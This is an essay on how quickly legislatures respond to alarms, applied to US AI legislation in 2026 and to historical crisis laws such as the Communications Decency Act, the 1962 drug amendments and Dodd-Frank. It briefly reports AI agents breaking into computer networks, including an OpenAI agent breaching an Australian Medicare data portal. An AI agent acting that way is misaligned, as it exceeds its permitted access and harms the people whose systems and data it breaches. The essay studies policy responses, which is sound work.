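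On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in September 2025 to have the Energy Department test advanced AI.

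### The September alarm

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build machines that improve themselves. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone.

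The resignation caused a much bigger stir than the break-ins had. It gave reporters a person to write about, as the *Washington Post*'s profile of Frances Kelsey had in 1962. Coxon had also given up his shares in the company, so critics could not easily accuse him of seeking profit.

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. A Florida Republican asked for a special session. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others wanted a select committee, partly so that its members could learn the subject on behalf of the rest of Congress. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill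 as early as the following week.

The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the midterm elections. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Speaker Mike Johnson had no plans for a broad AI bill, although 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer. None of them had reached the floor, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. On 16 September, the House passed a bill about what data centres pay for electricity, a much narrower subject that Johnson had chosen.

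On 14 September President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX". In another post he argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great power over the companies. Johnson said the next day that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". The second-ranking Senate Republican, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican senators hardly discussed AI at their weekly policy lunch, though some took the risks seriously. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could later turn into law.

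The alarm helped sponsors who already had bills. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote and cited the break-ins as proof that AI agents could damage computer networks. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that Congress now passes large bipartisan bills most often during crises. His examples are the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022, but only the gun law responded to a particular event, the shooting that killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. President Biden signed it 32 days later.

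### A voluntary accord in three weeks

On 29 September, 21 days after Coxon's post and 15 days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed an agreement with the heads or senior executives of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers of the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

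- internal controls on what models can do, including on attempts to hack into outside systems
- a company team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though according to the text, Congress or regulators might eventually write the measures into law.

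A government task force began work in October on a 120-day timetable and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The director of national intelligence chairs it. Two weeks before the accord, Trahan had argued that the Commerce Department should be responsible, in public view, rather than the national security agencies.

The White House published the accord's first dates on 3 December. Each company is to hire an auditor and form its internal team by 31 December, and should aim to hold a first board review by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

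Like the National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA, the accord could take the place of a statute. It calls for outside auditors, which the guidelines did not, but companies that break it risk only embarrassment, whereas the institutes could withhold research money from laboratories that broke the guidelines. Critics quickly argued that the accord should not replace a law. Even before the signing, a coalition told Senate leaders in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary commitments would reach only as far as the companies allowed.

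### Three bills in December

In its letter of 16 September, which Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, the coalition asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. By early December each demand appeared in at least one serious bill, but no bill had become law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

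| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Status | New version of the July bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
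| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, think this delay is far too long given the pace of AI. The Act's sponsors had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

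The most important change to the FRONTIER Act since July is that it now leaves stronger state laws in place. The original version would have overridden state laws for three years, and it lost the support of some Democrats and safety groups as a result. Obernolte, the original Republican sponsor, has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. If state laws are the reason, the sponsors have exchanged one group of opponents for another, and the bill could stall as the oil spill bill did.

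### How fast, by each measure

The table gives two measures for each law. It uses the open letter of March 2023 as the first credible warning, which is debatable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a widely read book on the danger, in 2014, and counting from then would add about nine years to every figure in the last column.

| | First serious bill | Law signed | Bill-to-law time | Warning-to-law time |
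|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 3 years 2 months | 15 months |
| California | February 2024 (SB 1047) | September 2025 (SB 53) | 20 months | 30 months |
| New York | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | 33 months |
| US Congress | September 2025 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | None by 5 December 2026 | More than 14 months so far | More than 44 months so far |

The EU went from warning to law fastest because its bill was already two years old when the letter appeared. New York took the least time to turn a bill into law, and it could borrow much of its final text from California. Both cases suggest that laws pass faster when a text already exists, even if it comes from another government.

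Event-to-law time is harder to apply here because no event triggered the state laws. For Congress, the obvious starting point is Coxon's post. Hashim and colleagues published their comparison on 4 December, 87 days after the post, and the 1962 drug amendments also took 87 days. The 1938 drug law and the oil spill law took much longer, so the fact that Congress had not passed an AI law by December does not yet mean that the alarm failed.

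### Which conditions were missing

In September, Congress had bills ready that were better than usual. Members had introduced dozens (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and members of both parties had worked for months on the FRONTIER Act. The act still did not reach the floor, so having a prepared bill was not enough.

AI lacked a visible victim. Nobody had died in the break-ins, and Coxon was warning about a future catastrophe, so politicians could dispute the danger. They could not do that with the elixir deaths. One senior Democrat on a House committee anonymously told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. Recombinant DNA also lacked a visible victim in 1977, and no federal law followed.

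The opponents also differed from those in most earlier cases. Companies fought the drug, oil and ozone rules, but in September several AI companies were asking for regulation. In his "hoax" post, Trump complained that an industry's leaders were calling for rules that could bankrupt them. But industry money funded opposition to strict rules in the midterm campaigns, so the companies were at least divided. Division within an industry does little to help a bill when its opponents can block it themselves, as the Speaker and the president did here.

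The approaching election also delayed legislation in the United States, whereas an approaching election had hurried Australia's law on violent videos through in 2019. Many Democrats told Solender that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and a party that expects to control the agenda in January has little reason to accept its opponents' terms in September. Democrats won both chambers, and their bills will start again in a Congress whose leaders want a law. Trump will still be able to veto it, however, and Senate Republicans will probably still have enough votes for a filibuster.

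The breadth of the bills fits the predictions less clearly. The House passed its narrow bill on data centres during the alarm, but the Kill Switch Act, also fairly narrow, got no vote. The proposed remedies became broader between July and December, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory better than Downs's, although proposing a remedy is much easier than passing a law.

### Australia and China

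In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning new rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

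The gap of about three months shows why AI incidents can be slow to become focusing events. An oil spill is visible from the air, but a break-in by an AI agent may be visible only in computer logs, so when the public learns of it depends on who reads the logs and whom they tell. Rules such as California's 15-day reporting limit could shorten the gap, but only for officials in places with such rules.

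Australia can legislate quickly, as its law on violent videos showed, but in 2026 it had no deaths to respond to and no election due until 2028. The company involved was also foreign, and its AI agent may have broken existing hacking laws, so it was less obvious what a new law should forbid.

China acted earlier than any Western government. In July 2023, seven and a half months after ChatGPT appeared, its regulators issued binding agency rules on chatbots and similar services offered to the public. The rules required security assessments of many of these services and control of their political content. The government had also put a general AI law on its legislative plan for 2023, but in November 2026 the economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life of a system (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November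 2026). As in the case of gene-edited babies, a government that can order companies to comply has less need to pass a law quickly.

### The case against haste

Opponents of a quick law had serious arguments as well as partisan ones. Johnson warned that the United States would lose its lead over China if it paused AI development, and that heavy rules could "smother American innovation". Trump argued that AI and data centres would drive economic growth more than oil or the internet had, and that slow American permits were already pushing Google to build in Finland. Moran, a supporter of regulation who co-wrote the Kill Switch Act, also urged caution, asking for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

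The strength of the China argument depends on the rule. If an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rival and every new model must wait 30 days for a government review, its lead falls to five months and stays there, provided it can train its next model during the review. If a rule instead slows the growth of its models' capabilities by a third, the company takes eighteen months to make twelve months' progress. Its rival makes eighteen months' progress in that time and catches up. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth than to audits or incident reports. Johnson directed his remark at a moratorium, which Sanders wanted but most of the proposed bills did not include.

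The argument also assumes that China will not slow down. Trump wrote in September that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Seven weeks later, China's planning agency promised new safety standards. That promise is not a law, and Chinese rules may be mild or loosely enforced, but China's existing chatbot rules have not kept its companies from competing.

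Poor design is probably a better argument for delay. The EU measures a model's danger partly by the amount of computation used to train it, which regulators can count but which may be a poor guide to what the model can do. Newsom made much the same objection when he vetoed California's SB 1047. The year's delay that followed produced a milder law that was easier to pass and to carry out. However, that law still uses training computation and the developer's revenue to decide whom it covers, so it did not resolve his objection.

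Delay also does more harm when a technology changes quickly. A federal law passed in mid-2027 with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait would take full effect around the end of 2028. Supporters of waiting must show that an extra year of study would improve the law enough to outweigh the harm that unregulated systems might do in the meantime. Incident reports and audits produced under laws such as SB 53 and SB 315 will make both sides' claims easier to judge.

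### Will a warning shot bring a law?

Some people who worry about AI expect that a "warning shot", a frightening incident large enough to convince politicians but small enough to survive, will bring laws that argument alone could not. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, disagrees. She thinks an incident will not produce a law unless people have already organised around the issue.

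The events of 2026 partly support the optimists. In 15 days, the break-ins and Coxon's warning moved Trump from talk of a "hoax" to an accord. They also turned general calls for action into detailed bills. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Congress may yet pass one of them, in which case historians will probably treat September 2026 as the start of the story.

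The break-ins were the nearest thing to a warning shot in AI so far, but they did not bring about that change alone. The strongest reaction in Congress came only when an insider explained plainly what he thought they were leading to. Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu and Trahan could use the alarm because they had already written their bills. The letter to Senate leaders went out eight days after Coxon's post, which would have been difficult if its signatories had not known one another. California and New York passed laws without any warning shot, after sponsors had spent a year or more bargaining. These events fit Elmore's view.

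In September 2026 there were organised campaigners, prepared bills and enormous public alarm, but the House still left without voting. Organising may be necessary for a law, but it was not sufficient while the Speaker and the president were opposed. We cannot tell from 2026 whether it is necessary, because there was no comparable alarm about AI in a country where nobody had prepared for one.

Believers in warning shots can reply that the real one has not happened yet, because nobody died. This is reasonable, since deaths draw much more attention than other harm. But if they dismiss every incident that fails to produce a law as too small, no evidence could count against their theory. They could avoid this by stating in advance how much harm they think would be enough. Elmore's side may similarly be tempted to blame each failure on too little organising, and could state in advance which groups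 and bills would count as enough.

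## How hurried laws have worked out

Researchers have rarely tested whether hurried laws turn out worse than slow ones. Opponents of a quick AI law assume they do, as do many lawyers, whose usual example in Britain is the Dangerous Dogs Act.

How quickly a law follows an event is a poor guide to how carefully anyone read the text. The 1938 drug law passed less than nine months after the elixir deaths, but most of it had already been debated for five years. Haste does more damage when legislators and outsiders have little chance to examine a bill before the vote, as when Australian senators passed the violent video bill without having seen it.

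"Worse" also needs a measure, and each of the obvious ones can mislead. A foolish law can survive a court challenge. An amendment may mean that a law failed or that somebody repaired it. California's legislature corrected the privacy law it had passed in a week within three months, and voters made it stricter in 2020. A law that officials never enforce may attract no complaints. The effect on harm matters most, but measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the law. The effect on innovation is even harder to measure, because it involves products that never appeared.

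### The Communications Decency Act

In February 1995, when most Americans had never used the internet, Senator James Exon of Nebraska introduced a bill to extend the rules on indecent telephone calls to computer networks. He showed colleagues a binder of pornographic pictures from the internet. No committee had held a hearing on his proposal when the Senate voted 84 to 16 on 14 June to add it to a large telecommunications bill.

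Less than two weeks later, *Time* magazine put "Cyberporn" on its cover, with a picture of a shocked child at a keyboard. The article relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, published in a law journal that was not peer-reviewed. *Time* reported that 83.5 percent of the pictures in certain newsgroups, the internet's public discussion boards, were pornographic. Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that the figure described some 900,000 images, all on the internet.

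Most of Rimm's files came from private bulletin boards that sold pornography to adults who dialled in. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, professors at Vanderbilt University, used Rimm's own figures to show that newsgroups with pornographic pictures carried only about a third of 1 percent of internet traffic. Those newsgroups carried about 3 percent of newsgroup messages, and all newsgroups together carried 11.5 percent of internet traffic (0.03 × 0.115). *Time* reported the criticisms within weeks. The study did not cause the Senate's vote, which came before the article appeared, but it gave supporters a number to quote while the House was still deciding.

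Two House members, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wanted companies, rather than the government, to do the filtering. In May a New York court had ruled that an investment firm could sue the online service Prodigy over a user's post, because Prodigy acted as a publisher by removing some messages. The ruling made it legally safer for a service to remove nothing. Under the Cox–Wyden amendment, which became Section 230, a service is not legally the publisher of what its users post, and it can remove material in good faith without losing that protection. They introduced the proposal on 30 June, and the House adopted it on 4 August by 420 votes to 4.

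Negotiators put the indecency ban and the liability shield into the final bill, and President Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont voted against it because he thought it overly broad, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The Act made it a crime to post "indecent" or "patently offensive" material that a minor could see. Offenders faced up to two years in jail, a fine of $250,000 or both, according to the ACLU, which sued on the day of the signing.

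Congress had provided for a quick test of the law by sending constitutional challenges to a panel of three judges and from there straight to the Supreme Court (Seltzer, *Internet Law 2005*, 2005). The panel blocked the indecency provisions in June 1996. On 26 June 1997, less than 17 months after they became law, the Supreme Court (1997) struck them down. All nine justices found fault with them. Most websites and chat rooms had no practical way to check a reader's age, so the ban would have silenced speech that adults had a right to. The majority also criticized Congress for making no detailed findings and holding no hearings on the problem, so haste contributed to the provisions' defeat.

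A slower Congress might not have done much better. In 1998 it passed the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial websites and defined the forbidden material more narrowly. Courts blocked that law too, and it never took effect. In 2025, when websites could check ages more easily, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to do so.

Nobody had challenged Section 230, which still protects platforms thirty years later. It went from introduction to a House vote in five weeks, so it was at least as hurried as the ban. Its supporters credit it with making social media and customer reviews possible, while critics say it removed companies' reason to deal with harmful posts. Haste cannot explain why the ban failed while Section 230 became one of the most important internet laws.

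### Fewer new drugs after 1962

The best-known attempt to measure the losses from a crisis law is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Peltzman. It examines the 1962 amendments, which required proof that a drug worked. Peltzman found that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a single active compound nobody had sold before from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

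To estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that they aim for a number that suits the size of the market and move part of the way toward it each year. He fitted this model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies actually introduced, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

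The drop in new drugs after the 1962 law would have been a benefit if the missing drugs had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs would have fallen as doctors learned from experience, but they hardly did. He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year from the missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition. Under pessimistic assumptions about doctors, the law saved $100 million to $150 million a year on ineffective drugs, but he thought the true saving was less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion a year that Americans then spent on drugs.

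Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek* in 1973, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes policymakers' reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly". Economists also disagreed among themselves. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) responded to Peltzman's article with a comment in the same journal, under the same main title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

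One weakness in Peltzman's analysis is that the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. His model, fitted to only 15 years of data, treats that fall as a market effect and predicts a recovery that never came. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until the 1970s, so other causes probably explain part of the missing recovery. But Peltzman also found that the number of new American drugs fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71, so the amendments probably explain a good part of the decline.

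Peltzman's estimate of the savings on ineffective drugs is more doubtful. He left out combinations of existing drugs, which the American Medical Association's experts often criticised, as he acknowledged. The FDA later reviewed products that it had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 (31 percent) ineffective. Many of these may have sold poorly, so the share of spending wasted on them could be much smaller than 31 percent. Even among the drugs Peltzman studied, the Association's experts had doubts about 16 of 80 from 1960–62 and only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He left the amendments' effect on safety to a separate study.

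Even if Peltzman was right, his findings are weak evidence about the effects of haste, because the effectiveness rule was the most thoroughly discussed part of the law, since Senator Kefauver had proposed it well before the thalidomide alarm.

### Financial laws after a crash

Legal scholars have argued most about haste in financial lawmaking. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Yale law professor Romano argues that Congress passes major financial laws during crises, before anyone understands what caused them, and so adopts existing proposals devised for other problems. In Romano's view, these proposals contain mistakes, which American checks and balances make hard to remove. Romano calls this pattern an "Iron Law" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*.

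Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at several large companies. It made outside auditors vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Congress copied this rule from a 1991 banking law without analysing whether it suited companies of every size. The rule proved expensive for small companies, and Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest. Romano traces these problems to Congress having a proposal ready, which Kingdon regarded as an advantage when a policy window opens.

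The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 left more to regulators. It is 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the main banking law of 1933, and it required 400 new rules. By the act's first anniversary, regulators had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that members of Congress delegate so much because it lets them take credit for acting and blame the agencies if the results are bad.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, replies that without a crisis there would be no reform. Investors are numerous and scattered, so they normally lose to banks, which are better organised and better funded. A crisis gives a politician a reason to organise the investors. Once the crisis passes, regulators water down the rules and enforce them weakly, and Congress then repeals parts of the law. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws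 have flaws but thinks they are usually fixed quickly.

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, found that Dodd-Frank was weakening faster than earlier reforms had. Regulators had never adopted its limits on bankers' incentive pay. Congress had raised the size threshold for the strictest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, although Coffee concedes that the original threshold was probably too low. Taub (2015), in *Regulating in the Light*, had already complained that the biggest banks were larger than before the crisis.

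Coffee's oldest example, Britain's Bubble Act of 1720, does not support him well. He presents it as an angry Parliament's reaction to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares, but it became law in June, months before the crash. Coffee himself mentions that the company supported the Act to get rid of competitors, so Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit explains it better.

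The two scholars disagree mainly over who has influence after a crisis. Romano argues that labour unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on finance all the time, and that businesses often oppose each other, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. The erosion of Dodd-Frank suggests that banks do regain influence, but some of what Congress and regulators removed may have been the kind of mistake Romano describes.

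Both scholars also assume that crises drive most financial laws. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes this, based on seven major American laws from 1913 to 2020. Some followed events other than crises, such as a close election or a merger of giant banks, and the proposals usually changed a good deal before they passed. If the paper is right, Congress adopts fewer ready-made solutions than Romano thinks, though seven famous laws may not be typical.

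Romano's own comparison weakens the case that haste is to blame. Central bankers and regulators from the leading economies negotiated the Basel accords, international rules on how much capital banks must hold, mostly over several years and with little press attention. She thinks the accords worsened the 2008 crisis by encouraging banks around the world to hold the same mortgage-related assets. She concludes that financial markets change too quickly for anyone to regulate them confidently, however long the rules take to write.

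### Measures that outlast the emergency

Unlike Coffee, the economist Robert Higgs expects crisis laws to stay rather than fade. In *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking*, Higgs (2009) describes a "ratchet effect", in which government grows during an emergency and never shrinks all the way back. In a crisis, people assume that delay is worse than error, so a request for debate looks like obstruction. Congress passed the economic stimulus of 2009 without hearings. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) adds that some emergency agencies, laws and court precedents remain afterwards, and that people have become used to a larger government.

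Higgs and Coffee may each be right about different laws. A measure is likely to last if an organised group wants to keep it. Intelligence agencies want to keep their surveillance powers, while banks want to get rid of rules on lending and pay. Higgs, who wants smaller government, supports his argument with examples he selected, which cannot show how often emergency measures disappear.

*Post-crisis Emergency Legislation Consolidation*, by Staronova, Lacková and Sloboda, is a more systematic study, though it covers lawmaking habits instead of the laws themselves. It examines all 536 legislative drafts that the Slovak cabinet passed from 2019 to 2021. Under the standard procedure, a ministry publishes a draft and invites comments, but a fast-track procedure for emergencies shortens or skips this step. The researchers found many drafts for which ministries had published no consultation details,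 or no information at all, without giving a reason.

| Period | Standard procedure | Fast track | Missing information, no reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before COVID-19 | 90% | 6% | About 4% |
| First wave, 2020 | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Second wave, 2020–21 | 45% | 26% | About 29% |
| May to December 2021 | 60% | 12.5% | 28% |

In 2020 the Slovak parliament took a median of five days to approve a fast-tracked law. One of these laws, which had nothing to do with the pandemic, let the government dismiss civil servants without justification and passed in less than two days. Even after the worst of the crisis, only 77 percent of the drafts that ministries did not link to COVID-19 went through the standard procedure.

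The pattern fits Higgs's ratchet, but a new government took office in Slovakia just as the pandemic began, and most of its ministers had never held executive office, so some of the decline may reflect inexperience. The last period also includes several weeks of a renewed state of emergency. The study did not examine whether the hurried laws worked any worse than the others.

### Laws that expire

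Slovakia's fast-tracked laws had no expiry dates. A sunset clause makes a law, or part of it, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An ordinary law stays in force unless its opponents get a repeal through every stage where it can be blocked. A sunset clause shifts that burden to the law's supporters, who have to get a renewal through.

Congress attached sunset clauses to the most disputed surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman 2011) contrasts this with Sarbanes-Oxley. The clauses changed little at first. In 2006 Congress made 14 of 16 expiring provisions permanent, and it renewed the other two several times with few changes. One of those two, Section 215, let the government obtain business records relevant to terrorism investigations. In 2013 the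 public learned from Edward Snowden's documents that the National Security Agency was secretly using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls.

Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. On 13 May the House voted 338 to 88 for the USA Freedom Act, which would end the bulk collection and leave the records with phone companies. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew the powers unchanged. On 23 May the House bill won 57 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and a two-month extension won only 45. Senator Rand Paul then refused to let the Senate speed up its procedure, and the powers lapsed. On 2 June the Senate passed the House bill by 67 votes to 32, and President Obama signed it that day.

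The deadline gave reformers leverage because the programme's defenders would have lost their powers without a new law. But a similar deadline in 2011 had produced no reform. That was before Snowden's disclosures, when few members of Congress understood what the NSA was doing. A sunset clause guarantees a vote, but how well legislators use it depends on what they know by then.

To address this problem, Romano proposes that financial laws expire after five or six years unless renewed, with the tests for judging them written into the statute. A panel of independent experts would collect the evidence and recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the committees ignored the recommendation, it would automatically go to a floor vote. She points out that 35 states adopted sunset reviews of their agencies in the late 1970s. No major agency was closed as a result, but the few assessments of the reviews,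 mostly qualitative, found them useful.

Coffee fears that industry would control the reviews. Romano answers that lobbyists would find it harder to get their way unnoticed, because a congressional hearing attracts more reporters than an agency's rule-making does. Yet expiry gives an advantage to whoever prefers no law, and this advantage is large because a renewal must pass many veto points. If a renewal had to pass eleven, with an independent 95 percent chance at each, it would succeed only 57 percent of the time (0.95¹¹). In practice the chances are not independent, since a popular law would pass most of the points together. Possible expiry helped critics of surveillance in 2015, but it would have helped banks in the case of Dodd-Frank.

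### Hurried and slower laws on the same subject

There is little evidence on whether haste itself makes laws worse, because researchers rarely compare hurried laws with slower ones on the same subject. The cases already described allow three rough comparisons.

| Subject | Hurried | Slower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 | Only the 1852 Act measurably reduced explosions |
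| Indecency online | Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Child Online Protection Act, 1998 | Courts blocked both |
| Bank safety | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Basel accords before 2008 | Romano considers both largely misguided |

The steamboat laws are the only clear evidence for taking longer, and even that comparison is unfair to the hurried first Act. By 1852 Congress had seen it fail and knew more about what a better law needed. Preparation does not guarantee success either, as the European Union found with its AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses.

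American states could provide a better test, because many of them pass similar laws at different speeds. Researchers could record how many days the public had to read each bill before the final vote. Five years later, they could compare lawsuits, amendments, enforcement and the harm the laws were supposed to reduce. States may hurry when a problem is already severe, which would make hurried laws look worse than they are, so researchers would also have to allow for that.

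A fair comparison should also count the harm people suffer while a slower legislature deliberates, such as the steamboat deaths between the failed bill of 1832 and the Act of 1852.
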